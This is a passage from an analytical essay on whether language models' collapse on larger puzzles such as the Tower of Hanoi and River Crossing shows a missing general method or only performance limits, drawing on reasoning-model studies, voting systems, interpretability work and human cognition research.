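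The wrong moves suggest a possible bug in planning. Before its final attempt, Claude wrote that it would try to cross one pair at a time. The correct solution can also begin with one pair crossing and the agent coming back, but then the two agents have to cross together. Claude sent the second pair instead. A solver with this habit would also break the rule at move 3 with three pairs, and Claude's attempts typically failed close to that move.

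This is only a hypothesis based on one example, which the researchers may have chosen because it was striking. Anyone with the 25 three-pair attempts could test it by checking whether the error in most of them is sending a second pair across at move 3. If the errors occurred at different moves and broke the rule in different ways, unreliable checking would be the better explanation.

### When researchers rename a puzzle or make it trivial

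Researchers can test the effect of familiarity more directly by changing a puzzle's wording without changing its logic. In 2024, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested OpenAI's o1-preview on Blocks World puzzles and on disguised versions that used unrelated words for the objects and actions. The model solved about 98% of the ordinary puzzles and about 53% of the disguised ones.

That result fits neither hypothesis in its simplest form, because solutions tied to particular words would have failed almost completely, while a method that didn't depend on wording would have lost very little. Part of the drop may come from the extra work of reading and keeping track of confusing names, which would probably lead people to make more mistakes too. A version with unfamiliar but sensible names would help separate that difficulty from a reliance on familiar wording.

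Raju and Netrapalli's test with shuffled disk labels has the same difficulty. But the models could still solve short stretches of that puzzle, so they weren't simply reciting the usual list of moves.

Making a puzzle trivial removes the long calculation in which a model could slip. Suppose a farmer has to take one goat across a river in a boat that holds them both, so one crossing is enough. A model that answers with the seven crossings from the well-known puzzle about a wolf, a goat and a cabbage has used a remembered solution that this problem doesn't need.

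*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek et al., 2025) tested models on trivial versions of famous puzzles. Models that did very well on the originals tended to fail on the easy versions, often in ways that suggested they had memorised the originals. The same models could solve problems that needed the same logic but were described differently.

This is strong evidence that a model can follow a remembered solution instead of the question it was given. The models could use the necessary logic when a question didn't resemble a famous puzzle, so the failures don't show that they lacked it. The failures fit a system that has a correct method but doesn't reliably select it. Familiarity with River Crossing could therefore hurt as well as help, if the model recalls a solution to a similar puzzle with different rules.

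### Error types in the 2026 study of nine puzzles

Utsho and colleagues looked for patterns in the failures of six models on nine puzzles. They describe four mechanisms:

- On long tasks, models lost track of the current position. In the Tower of Hanoi, for instance, they moved disks that weren't on top.
- On puzzles with many interacting rules, models often stated the rules correctly but broke them, for example by repeating a digit in a Sudoku row.
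- In River Crossing and Checker Jumping, models made unsafe moves or legal moves that led to dead ends.
- Longer working didn't reliably improve accuracy on harder puzzles, and the working sometimes became repetitive or broke off.

We would expect slips or limited memory to make a model lose track of the position over a long task. When a model breaks a rule it has just stated, that looks more like a fault in applying the rule, which could affect a short task too. The observation about longer working describes when models fail, but doesn't identify a type of error.

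The paper doesn't report how often each mechanism occurred or compare the errors from repeated attempts, so we can't tell whether a model that repeated a Sudoku digit would repeat it again in the same place. Its conclusion that many failures are "structural" reasonably describes the broken rules, but it doesn't establish that the models have stable faulty procedures.

Some of the puzzle results are also hard to interpret. The printed checking program for Checker Jumping allows a checker to jump over one of its own colour, which the stated rules forbid. The program could therefore have counted some invalid solutions as correct, which makes the successes more doubtful than the failures. For the Rubik's Cube, the paper lists the scramble as the input. A model that sees the scramble can solve the cube by undoing its moves in reverse order, so it may not have had to plan anything.

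Sudoku is one of the world's best-known puzzles, yet only Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro solved even its lowest level. Familiarity with the rules may help much less than having seen the answer many times. Models could have seen the shortest solution to an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi often, because it is always the same, but each Sudoku has its own solution.

### What heuristics inside a model can add up to

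A model's written errors are indirect evidence of its procedure, but researchers can also study the calculations inside it. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the parts of language models that produce the answers to short arithmetic problems. They described a *bag of heuristics*, in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a number in a certain range. Together these neurons can make the right answer the most probable, though none of them finds it alone. The researchers found no single procedure like the one children learn at school.

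In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition. For 36 + 59, one path through the model estimated the size of the answer while another computed its last digit, 5. The model combined the two to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had found the answer, the model described the usual method of carrying a one. A model's explanation of its method can therefore be wrong even when its answer is right, which is another reason to be cautious about the River Crossing example.

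An estimate and the last digit are enough to find any two-digit sum, as long as the estimate narrows the answer to ten consecutive numbers. For example, if the answer is between 88 and 97 and ends in 5, it must be 95. For ten-digit sums, the estimate would have to be accurate to within ten in several billion. The method would therefore stop working at some size unless the model could split a long sum into smaller ones.

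Carrying on paper does this. Each column has two digits and either a carried 1 or no carry, which makes $10 \times 10 \times 2 = 200$ possible cases. Someone who has memorised all 200 can add numbers of any length by working through the columns and passing on each carry. The faulty adder from earlier has the same table, except that ten cases are wrong.

A system can rely on memorised pieces and still have a general mechanism, as long as the pieces cover every case and the system passes the result of each step correctly to the next. Evidence that a model uses heuristics for a short sum doesn't show whether it can do this for a long one.

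*Physics of Language Models* (2024) studied how errors begin in models trained on artificial school mathematics problems. To solve one, a model has to work out which quantities it needs and which it can already calculate. The researchers trained detectors to read this information from the model's internal state. In the wrong solutions, the first error mainly came from treating a quantity as needed or ready to calculate when it wasn't. The researchers could detect some of these mistakes before the model wrote the first step.

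They concluded that many reasoning mistakes are systematic and don't come only from randomness in generating text. This is good evidence that an error can begin before the model chooses a token. But a wrong internal state could still be an occasional slip. It would be systematic in Brown and Burton's sense only if the same kind of problem repeatedly produced the same wrong state.

### Internal evidence that would settle the question

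Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that studying a model's internal workings could add to what we learn from its scores. Two models may behave identically even though one uses a sound method and the other relies on fragile shortcuts. Internal evidence can separate them only if claims about the mechanism are falsifiable, hold up when other researchers test them in new settings, and predict future behaviour.

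Many current findings don't meet this standard. Changing one internal component often affects several behaviours, and the same change may affect similar inputs differently. Different components can also seem to explain the same behaviour. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which researchers studying chat conversations identified a component linked to refusing requests, but the finding didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

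If every doctor in the training examples is a man and every man is a doctor, a neuron that responds to the word "doctor" might represent the profession or the gender, and we can't determine which from those examples. The same ambiguity arises in the Tower of Hanoi. A component that is active during correct moves might track the position of the disks or the model's place in a familiar list of moves. These always go together in the standard puzzle, but starting from an unusual arrangement of disks would separate them.

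For River Crossing, a researcher could look for components that track who is on each bank. Changing them so that A1 appears to be on the other side should make the model reject exactly the moves that would be unsafe without A1. The same components should work with two pairs and three, and with husbands and wives as well as actors and agents. If they do, and the model still fails with three pairs, it is tracking the people correctly but using that information badly. If they work only for familiar crossings, the case for a patchwork is much stronger. DeepSeek-R1 would be practical for this experiment because its weights are public and Shojaee and colleagues could run it on local servers.

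## Changing the conditions to see whether success returns

One way to investigate a sudden failure is to remove one suspected limit, leave the rest of the problem unchanged, and see whether the model succeeds again. Anyone can do this, even with commercial models, which few researchers can look inside.

As with any appeal to a performance limit, the predictions have to come before the test. Otherwise, if an aid restores success, a defender of the model can say that the model had the ability all along, and a critic can say that the aid supplied it. The table gives predictions for five aids.

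| Aid | General method with performance limits | Patchwork |
|---|---|---|
| The algorithm | Little change, if the model already knew it | A large gain if the model can follow instructions, otherwise little change |
| A written record of the current position | Fewer errors, especially late in a long solution | A gain mainly in familiar positions |
| One step per request | Errors per step stay about as rare on larger puzzles | Errors become common in unfamiliar positions |
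| A vote among repeated answers | Success returns, because slips are scattered | The same wrong answer keeps winning |
| A program instead of a list of moves | A correct program, even after a change of rules | A correct program for the textbook puzzle only |

Supplying the algorithm is the weakest of these tests, because "little change" fits both hypotheses. It's also the one that Apple ran.

### Supplying the algorithm

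Shojaee and colleagues added pseudocode, an outline of a program, to their prompts for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping. Accuracy did not improve meaningfully on either puzzle and still collapsed at about the same size.

Since the models already had a method, the result points to trouble executing it. The result is not very surprising for the Tower of Hanoi, because the researchers think the standard solutions are probably in the models' training data, so the pseudocode may have given the models no new information.

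The Apple researchers had expected that following an algorithm would take much less computation than devising one. When the models still failed after being given the algorithm, the researchers inferred a limitation in checking and following logical steps, and suggested "a more fundamental failure mode". They have a point, because a solver that can't follow a correct procedure isn't much use on long problems. But a slip rate doesn't depend on where the procedure came from, so a solver that slips once in 150 moves will probably keep doing so when it is given the algorithm.

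The Checker Jumping version was meant to answer critics who said that the models had just memorised the Tower of Hanoi algorithm. Unlike that algorithm, the Checker Jumping pseudocode describes a backtracking search, which tries each checker in turn and goes back when it gets stuck. Even with two checkers a side, a solver who follows it literally goes down two wrong branches, six moves in all, before finding the eight-move solution. With four a side there is far more to search. The models still had to discover which moves worked, so this was hardly a test of executing prescribed steps. A fairer aid would have been the short method in which the colours take turns in runs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on.

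The Tower of Hanoi pseudocode is a real algorithm, but it is awkward to follow by hand. It solves the puzzle for ten disks by calling itself for nine, then eight, and so on, so the solver has to remember up to ten unfinished calls at once. In both prompts, the researchers also told the models only that they *could* use the algorithm, and we can't tell from the scores whether the models did.

### Asking for a program instead of moves

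Lawsen did the reverse and asked the models for the algorithm, as a function in the programming language Lua that prints the solution for 15 disks. He reports "very high accuracy" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and says they finished in under 5,000 tokens. He doesn't give the number of trials or successes, and says in a footnote that he couldn't afford enough trials for a strong statistical test.

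A program that solves the puzzle with three disks will solve it with 15 if you change one number, so this test doesn't get harder as the puzzle grows. It does show that the models could write a procedure that works for every size.

One objection is that the program is a standard exercise, so a model could reproduce it from memory without being able to adapt it. In that case, one patch in the patchwork happens to be a general program.

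A small rule change would help to separate the two. Suppose the smallest disk may move only between neighbouring pegs. The puzzle is still solvable. Whenever the usual solution moves that disk from one outer peg to the other, the disk can stop at the middle peg on the way, because it can rest on any other disk. With an odd number of disks, the textbook program's first move is now illegal, so a model that adapted the program correctly would have done more than recite it.

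Shojaee and colleagues also explain why they didn't let the models use tools. They compare a model with a student who complains about having to do integration by hand when software could give the answer instantly. The teacher already has the answer and wants to find out what the student understands. The researchers argue that allowing tools would raise scores without improving reasoning.

This seems fair if the model calls a puzzle solver that someone else wrote, but Lawsen's models wrote the program themselves. They are more like a student who writes the integration software. She has shown more understanding than she would by doing ten integrals by hand if she worked the program out herself, but less if she copied it. The Apple researchers nearly accept this when they concede that tool use becomes valuable where no code for the problem is known and the model has to develop it.

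They also ask how a model that can't reliably carry out a sequence of steps could write complex code. A model that is unreliable over a thousand steps could still correctly write a loop that performs them, because a loop takes only a few lines to write however many times it runs.

### A few moves at a time

If the length of the answer is the obstacle, asking for only a few moves at a time should remove it. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tried this with Gemini 2.5 Pro on three to ten disks, with ten trials at each size. Each request started from the position the model had reached and called for a fixed number of further moves. The model still failed consistently at about eight disks and above.

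They concluded that output limits can't be the whole explanation and that the models also have cognitive limits. The first conclusion is well supported for this model, but the second is less secure, because splitting a 255-move solution into short requests still leaves 255 chances for error, and a wrong move in one request carries over into the next.

Splitting the solution also adds a demand, because a model that starts halfway through the puzzle has to work out the next move from the positions of the disks, while a model that writes the whole list can continue a familiar pattern from the start.

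In a second experiment, two copies of the model took turns, each inferring the current position from the other's latest moves. The pair began to struggle at four disks, which takes only 15 moves to solve. In most trials they made no illegal moves but shuffled the disks back and forth indefinitely. The researchers take the copies' continued use of many tokens as a sign that they judged the puzzle solvable. A simpler explanation is that neither copy could determine how far the procedure had got. A single copy did better at the same sizes, so the failure is mostly evidence about the turn-taking arrangement.

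### How a hundred pairs can be easier than three

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also tested River Crossing, using only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably got 100 pairs across the river in a boat that holds four. This seems hard to reconcile with Apple's finding that reasoning models collapsed at three pairs.

The size of the boat explains much of this success. A boat for four holds two complete pairs, so the solver only has to find a two-move pattern, in which two pairs cross and one pair brings the boat back, and repeat it until everyone is across. Nobody ever leaves their partner, so the rule about actors and agents never restricts a move. For $N$ pairs this takes $2N-3$ crossings, or 197 for 100 pairs, which is consistent with the paper's figure of up to 200 moves.

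When the boat holds only two or three people, the pairs have to split up, so the solver has to check who is with whom. Gemini had the most trouble with the four-pair and five-pair puzzles when the boat held three. Both puzzles were in Apple's study, and both are far shorter than the 100-pair one.

The model was different too. According to the paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with crossings in a two-person boat. At most three pairs can cross in such a boat, so this presumably includes the puzzle that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 failed to solve. The paper tested neither of those models. It therefore can't support the claim in its abstract that Apple's River Crossing results depend on unsolvable puzzles, especially as the failures began at three pairs, which can be solved. Its results show that a score on 100 pairs can be weaker evidence of a general method than a score on five.

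### A vote on every move

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin combined several aids in a system that solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, making more than a million moves without a mistake. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, non-reasoning model from OpenAI.

Each request gave the model the previous move, the current position and a strategy:

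- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise.
- If it did, make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

The model replied with one move and the resulting position, and the system passed these to the next request. No reply had to consider more than one earlier move.

The system asked for each move several times, until one answer was ahead of every other by $k$ votes. If a single reply is right with probability $p$, and all the wrong replies agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

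$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

With $p = 99\%$ and a required lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in 970,000 moves, which would give only about a one-in-three chance of finishing the 20-disk puzzle. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to about 99%. Keeping the lead at three but improving the model to $p = 99.9\%$ raises it to 99.9%.

The system also discarded replies that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. About 0.1% of short replies were wrong, compared with about 10% of those longer than about 700 tokens. In one of these long replies, the model misjudged which moves were legal and then repeated itself until it reached the length limit.

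Before the full run, the researchers measured error rates on single moves and found that they hardly changed as the number of disks grew. This matches the prediction in the table for a model that has a general method and is asked for one step per request. In Apple's study, by contrast, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong earlier on the same opening moves when there were more disks. Working from a short, fresh prompt seems to remove whatever made each step harder in larger puzzles, at least for the models tested here.

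Voting is a useful test because it adds no knowledge of the puzzle and only selects the answer the model already gives most often. If voting restores success, the right move must have been the model's most common answer at almost every step.

One step, move 10,241, came closer to failing and needed 18 votes. In both of the wrong replies that the researchers print, the model read one peg upside down, mistaking disk 14 at the bottom of the stack for the top disk, and proposed moving disk 13 onto it. If this had been the model's most common answer, more voting would only have made the system more likely to choose it.

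### When the votes agree on a mistake

Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found a puzzle where that happens. They read the earlier Apple result as a sign that models struggle with execution rather than planning. They gave models a proper strategy for each puzzle, and the one for Checker Jumping helped much more than a backtracking search. This strategy describes the positions from which no solution is possible, and any legal move that avoids them is correct.

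The researchers first compared two ways of breaking up the work. In one, the model wrote any number of moves in a response, and they restarted it from wherever it stopped. In the other, it made one move per request. Restarting already removes the need for one very long answer, but single moves generally worked better, so for most of the models the earlier working was itself a source of error. GPT-5.2, however, did better with restarts on larger puzzles.

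On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% at every step. On Checker Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps but got a few wrong more than half the time. Voting can't repair such a step if the wrong answers agree. With $p = 40\%$, the formula gives the right answer a 23% chance of winning if the required lead is three votes, and less than a 2% chance if it is ten.

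The table shows how often two of the models completed the puzzle. The last column is the researchers' own method, LEAD.

| Model | Checkers a side | One move per request | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini | 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2 | 13 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
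| GPT-5.2 | 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle with 14 checkers a side, none with 15, and nearly all with 16. One or two bad steps at a particular size can ruin an otherwise reliable run. Someone who had tested only up to 15 would have wrongly reported a collapse there.

The models usually chose the right move and then wrote out the new board incorrectly. On its hardest steps, o4-mini mostly dropped a red checker from a long row of identical red ones, while GPT-5.2 added a blue one. So an error can be systematic without any fault in the strategy for the puzzle, although the table of predictions counts a wrong answer that consistently beats the right one as evidence for a patchwork. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers or the positions to prevent such errors, but they haven't tested this.

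The one-move method partly created this problem, because every reply has to include the full board so that the next request can start from it. Apple's models only had to list their moves.

LEAD starts by prompting the model for the next move several times. If all the answers agree, it accepts that move. If not, the model writes out the next eight moves, once from the current position and once from the position before. LEAD throws away any attempt that conflicts with moves already made and counts the remaining attempts' votes on the disputed move.

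This works because a model can do better on a step when it starts earlier than when it starts at that step. On the hardest step for GPT-5.2 with 15 checkers a side, the model was right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one step earlier and 100% when it started two steps earlier. The board and the correct move at that step were the same each time, so the 50% doesn't show that the model lacked the ability to make the move.

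With 13 checkers a side, o4-mini used about seven million tokens for a 195-move solution with LEAD, compared with about 460,000 for single replies. For GPT-5.2 on the largest puzzle, Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of initial answers to 70 because smaller groups too often agreed on a mistake. This change is sensible, but it makes the 80% in the last row weaker as a test because they adjusted the procedure to fit the errors.

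### Whether the aid contains the ability

When a model succeeds only with an external aid, how much credit the model deserves depends on whether the aid contains the ability in question or only supplies memory and checking, as pencil and paper do for people.

One way to test whether the ability to choose moves comes from the model or the system around it is to replace the model with a program that picks legal moves at random. If this program replaced GPT-4.1 mini in the 20-disk puzzle, it would never have more than three legal moves to choose from, but voting would not favour the right one, and the system would go wrong almost immediately. Voting and record-keeping therefore don't supply the ability to choose a move. A backtracking search run by an outside program does, because it would eventually solve Checker Jumping even if it tried the moves in random order.

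The strategy in the prompt is a complete method for the Tower of Hanoi with an even number of disks, so the million-move run is not evidence that GPT-4.1 mini could have found one itself. The researchers distinguish "insight" from "execution" and say that they tested only execution. They also report that this is the strategy language models suggest most often when they aren't given one, so the models deserve some credit for it. For a different puzzle, though, someone would have to write a new strategy and decide how to record the position.

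A preliminary experiment in the same paper comes closer to testing the model's own methods, because the model chose how to divide the work. The researchers told GPT-4.1 mini to split long multiplications into simpler problems, solve them and combine the results, with votes at each stage. With enough votes, it multiplied two five-digit numbers correctly every time, and two six-digit numbers about 95% of the time.

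*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an aid that does contain the missing ability. Language models answered questions by moving through a network of linked facts, where a promising-looking link can lead to a dead end. A model that picked the best-looking link each time did much worse as the route grew longer. The researchers then added an outside search procedure that simulates several moves ahead and uses the results to help choose the next one. With this procedure, a small model, LLaMA-8B, often outperformed GPT-4o working without it.

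This improvement is good evidence that the models had lacked the ability to look ahead. The search procedure did the planning, so the result doesn't show that LLaMA-8B could plan all along. LEAD also looks ahead, but the model itself writes the future moves, so it deserves more of the credit. When Wang and colleagues also forced a correct first choice, every strategy did equally well. This places the problem at the start of the route, although forcing that choice gives away part of the answer.

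### Supplying the prerequisites one at a time

Hu, Potetz and colleagues (2026), in *Where MLLMs Fail and Why*, turn this kind of experiment into a general scheme. They study multimodal models, which take images and video as well as text. They divide each task into smaller questions, some of which a model has to answer before it can answer others, and they measure its accuracy on a question under three conditions:

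- *Natural capability* is its accuracy without help.
- *Intrinsic capability* is its accuracy when the prompt contains correct answers to the earlier questions.
- *Resilience capability* is its accuracy when the prompt contains wrong answers to them.

If giving the model correct answers to the earlier steps raises its accuracy a lot, the trouble was mainly in those steps. If accuracy stays low, the model probably can't do the step being tested. Across 12 models, correct answers raised accuracy from 0.41 to 0.72 on tasks that Hu and colleagues class as cognitive, and removed 54% of the errors. On spatial and temporal tasks, 72 to 75% of the errors remained. Much of the models' apparent weakness in reasoning, which had looked like their weakest area, came from earlier steps.

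The researchers also supply the earlier answers one at a time. If accuracy is $A_0$ without help and $A_1$ with a single answer supplied, the share of failures that this answer repairs is

$$S = \frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}.$$

In one task, supplying a single answer raised accuracy from 0.27 to 0.65, which gives $S = 0.52$. On average, supplying the most useful single answer produced 84% of the gain from supplying all of them. That answer was rarely the one to the question the models found hardest, so the lowest score alone doesn't reliably identify the bottleneck.

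Surprisingly, the wrong answers improved accuracy on the cognitive tasks in 10 of the 12 models. Perhaps even a wrong answer shows a model which steps to take. Whatever the reason, an improvement after we supply an aid doesn't prove that the model used the information in it.

Apple's test would have been stronger with a control that gave the models pseudocode containing a mistake, on a puzzle small enough for them to solve. If they still solved it just as often, they would be ignoring the pseudocode, and the fact that correct pseudocode didn't help on larger puzzles would be no evidence that they can't follow an algorithm.

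The scheme depends on a good list of earlier steps. If a researcher had listed only the current board and the strategy as prerequisites for Checker Jumping, o4-mini would still have failed at 13 checkers a side with both supplied. The researcher would then have diagnosed an intrinsic deficit in the game, when the actual difficulty was copying a long row of identical letters.

River Crossing with three pairs is worth testing this way because slips alone explain the failures there so poorly. A researcher could give DeepSeek-R1 a correct record of who is on each bank after every move. If it then succeeds, it had been losing track of people. If it still fails, the researcher could also list the safe boatloads, so it no longer has to check the rule. If it still chooses safe moves that don't lead to a solution, there is much stronger evidence that it lacks a method for planning the crossing.

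## What people's failures on long tasks show

People also do well on small versions of a problem and then fail suddenly on larger ones. Most English speakers understand "The dog that the cat chased ran away", in which one clause sits inside another. Almost everyone gets lost when one more clause is put inside that. In *The language faculty that wasn't*, the psychologists Christiansen and Chater give the example "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away". This sentence follows the rules of English and means that the mouse bit the cat, the cat chased the dog, and the dog ran away.

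"The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away" is hard to follow because its clauses are nested. "The mouse bit the cat that chased the dog that ran away" also has twelve words and means roughly the same, but it is easy to follow because each new clause comes at the end. In the nested version, the reader has to keep two clauses unfinished while reading a third, then match the verbs to the nouns in reverse order. The rule for adding a clause is the same at every depth, so a more deeply nested sentence is a larger instance of the same problem, but comprehension collapses at about three clauses.

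### An unlimited grammar or a limited one

In *Finitary Models of Language Users*, Miller and Chomsky (1963) held that people know a grammar that puts no limit on nesting, and that they fail to understand deeply nested sentences because their short-term memory is small. They compared the listener with a person who knows the rules of arithmetic perfectly but can't do many calculations in their head.

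Miller and Chomsky proposed a test much like adding a wheel to the ten-wheel adding machine. One device stores the whole grammar but has limited working space, while another is built to handle only the sentences the first can manage. Given more memory, only the first can handle deeper nesting without a redesign. They also described a mechanical procedure that takes a grammar of a common type and a number $m$, and produces a device that can analyse any sentence of that grammar nested up to $m$ deep. To handle deeper sentences, you only have to raise $m$.

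As evidence, they pointed out that people understand the same content when it is rearranged. Hardly anyone can follow "the cover that the book that John has has", but "John's book's cover" is easy. Long sentences without nesting also cause little trouble. They treated it as known that people improve with memory aids, and cited no experiment. They admitted that the topic had received almost no study and called their ideas speculations.

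Christiansen and Chater (1999), in *Toward a Connectionist Model of Recursion in Human Linguistic Performance*, explained the same failures without a stored grammar that allows unlimited nesting. They trained a neural network on simple artificial languages, and the relative difficulty of different structures was similar for the network and for people. Since the network had no such grammar, they argued that we don't need to assume people have one.

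They also cite studies of how people handle sentences like the one about the dog, the cat and the mouse. People read them aloud with the intonation of a list of random words, struggle to memorise or paraphrase them, and judge them ungrammatical. They improve only a little with training or when the meanings of the words give hints.

Some sentences nested to the same depth are much easier, though, such as "The book that the man who hired me wrote deals with politics", which *Discovery of a Recursive Principle* quotes. Readers know that men write books and books deal with politics, so they hardly have to keep track of which noun belongs to which verb. People's failures are therefore also somewhat uneven across sentences of the same depth.

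A later study, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), describes a limited mechanism in a neural network. A few units recorded whether a distant subject was singular or plural. Once those units were in use for the outermost noun, the network failed on a second long-distance pair of subject and verb nested inside the first. It still handled most ordinary language, because sentences with several nested dependencies are rare in writing and practically absent from speech.

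### The missing verb and what would settle the dispute

The sentence "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit ran away" is ungrammatical because the verb for "the cat" is missing. Yet English readers often accept sentences of this kind. Huang and Phillips describe this illusion across several languages in *When missing NPs make double center-embedding sentences acceptable*.

One explanation is that readers forget that another verb is due. But German readers usually notice when a verb is missing. German relative clauses end with their verb, so German readers get more practice at waiting for one. This fits Christiansen and Chater's view that the limit depends on experience, although practice might also help people use the same memory more efficiently. Huang and Phillips found a related illusion in Mandarin that raises questions about existing accounts. Readers accept sentences with three verbs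 that each need a subject and an object, even though the sentences contain only three noun phrases.

Based on the two-device test, an experimenter could give people a memory aid but no lesson about nesting, and see whether they can understand more deeply nested sentences. Printed text is not enough of an aid, because people still get lost when they can reread the sentence. They seem to lose track of which clauses are unfinished. With a pencil, a patient reader can bracket each clause and work out a sentence nested five deep.

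Miller and Chomsky would take that as evidence of the general grammar. Christiansen and Chater could reply that the reader is solving a written puzzle with a technique learned at school, rather than with the ability we use to understand speech. A test between the two views would need an aid that stores unfinished clauses without showing the reader how to match them. If people could then immediately understand sentences nested several levels deeper, they probably had the general method already. If they improved only on the depths and patterns they had practised, a limited mechanism would be more likely.

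### How people do on the Tower of Hanoi and on long sums

There is much less doubt about whether people can have a general method for arithmetic, because schools teach one. The Tower of Hanoi also has a method that people can learn and explain. Psychologists have used the puzzle for decades, mostly with three to five disks.

In 1979, Anzai and Simon described a person who solved the five-disk puzzle several times in one session. She began by searching for moves and worked towards the recursive method without being taught it. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985) compared disguised versions of the puzzle with the same underlying structure. Some versions took people 16 times as long as others on average. People did better once they had practised the rules enough to apply them without much thought. A change of wording can therefore make a puzzle much harder for people too, as it did for o1-preview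 on disguised Blocks World puzzles.

In *What One Intelligence Test Measures*, Carpenter, Just and Shell (1990) taught college students the recursive strategy for the Tower of Hanoi, then gave them puzzles that increased in size from three disks to eight. Several students couldn't complete the larger puzzles correctly. Students made more errors on moves that required them to set up several subgoals first, such as moving the largest disk, which required planning where every smaller disk should go.

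The students knew the procedure and had practised it on small puzzles, but they still made mistakes on larger ones. This resembles Apple's finding that supplying the algorithm didn't help. Students who made more errors on the puzzle also tended to make more on Raven's Matrices, a standard test of abstract reasoning, with a correlation of about 0.77. In people, the ability to carry out a procedure with many unfinished goals seems to go together with reasoning ability, so it is harder to dismiss such errors as merely clerical.

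Results for nine or more disks are hard to find, probably because the puzzles take so long. At two seconds a move, ten disks take 34 minutes and twelve take more than two hours.

Hitch (1978) studied mental addition of numbers such as 325 and 46. People made more errors the longer they had to remember a digit before using it or a partial result before writing it down. Written notes help by shortening these delays.

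People still make mistakes on paper. The Reactor Safety Study (1975), an assessment of American nuclear plants, says people get about 3 in 100 simple calculations wrong when they check their work but don't redo it on a fresh sheet. This figure is an engineering estimate, not an experimental result on long sums. At that error rate, people would get a series of 100 calculations entirely right only about 5% of the time.

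*Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*, a reply to the Apple study, mentions that language models can't multiply ten-digit numbers. Doing this by hand takes 100 single-digit products and a long addition, so a person with even a 1% chance of error on each product would get most answers wrong.

### William Shanks and the 528th digit of pi

William Shanks, an English schoolmaster, published π to 707 decimal places in 1873. He worked by hand with a formula that John Machin had found in 1706:

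$$\pi = 16\arctan\frac15 - 4\arctan\frac1{239}, \qquad \arctan x = x - \frac{x^3}{3} + \frac{x^5}{5} - \cdots$$

Shanks's calculation of π to 707 places needed about 650 terms, most of them hundreds of digits long. In the 1940s, D. F. Ferguson recalculated π with a different formula and found that Shanks's digits were wrong from the 528th onwards.

A grader like Apple's would give Shanks zero, yet nobody concludes that he didn't know how to calculate π, and with good reason. He published his method, and anyone can check that Machin's formula gives π. He also had 527 correct digits by 1853, when nobody else had published that many, so he couldn't have copied them.

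A mistake in Shanks's formula would have shown up almost immediately. If he had used 238 instead of 239, for example, he would have gone wrong at the fifth decimal place. But each term comes from long division, where a slip gives the wrong remainder and spoils the digits to its right, while leaving those to its left almost untouched. A late slip would therefore produce a long run of correct digits followed by wrong ones.

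When Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes 40 correct moves of an eight-disk solution and then an illegal one, that is much weaker evidence of a method than Shanks's record, because the model could have remembered the opening moves. Shanks also got well over 100,000 digits of intermediate results right before an error reached his answer, whereas DeepSeek-R1's scores imply about one slip in 150 moves. Shanks checked his work, so his record reflects both his accuracy and his corrections.

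### What the parity argument refutes

The inference from collapse to absence doesn't mention what kind of system is being tested, so we can apply it to people:

1. Suppose that a collapse on scaled instances is enough to show that a system has no general mechanism.
2. People who know long multiplication also collapse if the numbers are long enough and they have to work without aids.
3. It follows that these people have no general mechanism for multiplication.
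4. But they do have one, so the supposition is false.

This is the *parity argument*. It works better with arithmetic than with nested sentences, because Christiansen and Chater would accept that people have no general mechanism for unlimited nesting. Someone who uses nested sentences as the example first has to show that people do have one.

The argument refutes only the inference from collapse alone to the lack of a general mechanism. It shows that a system can have a general mechanism and still collapse, but not that any particular model has one, or that collapse is equally likely with and without one. For people, we have independent evidence of the method, as in Shanks's case, but someone still has to provide such evidence for a model.

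It also doesn't address arguments that rely on more than the collapse. Iman Mirzadeh, one of the Apple study's two lead authors, based their case on the models' written working, which he considered illogical, and on the models' failure to benefit from being given the algorithm. He told Marcus they were not arguing that people have no limits while models do. Carpenter, Just and Shell's students knew a working strategy and still failed, which partly answers the point about the algorithm. Their failures don't answer the point about illogical working, or explain why models fail on a river crossing that takes only 11 moves.

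### Whether people fail differently

Defenders of the original inference can reasonably reply that people show signs of understanding even when they fail, while models do not. But each supposed difference needs testing on current models.

People can usually explain the method they failed to carry out, and so can models. Models have written working programs for the Tower of Hanoi and proposed the strategy that GPT-4.1 mini used for its million moves. Their explanations aren't always accurate. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku described carrying a one when it had added in another way. But competence can't require an explanation, because most native speakers can't state the grammar of their own language.

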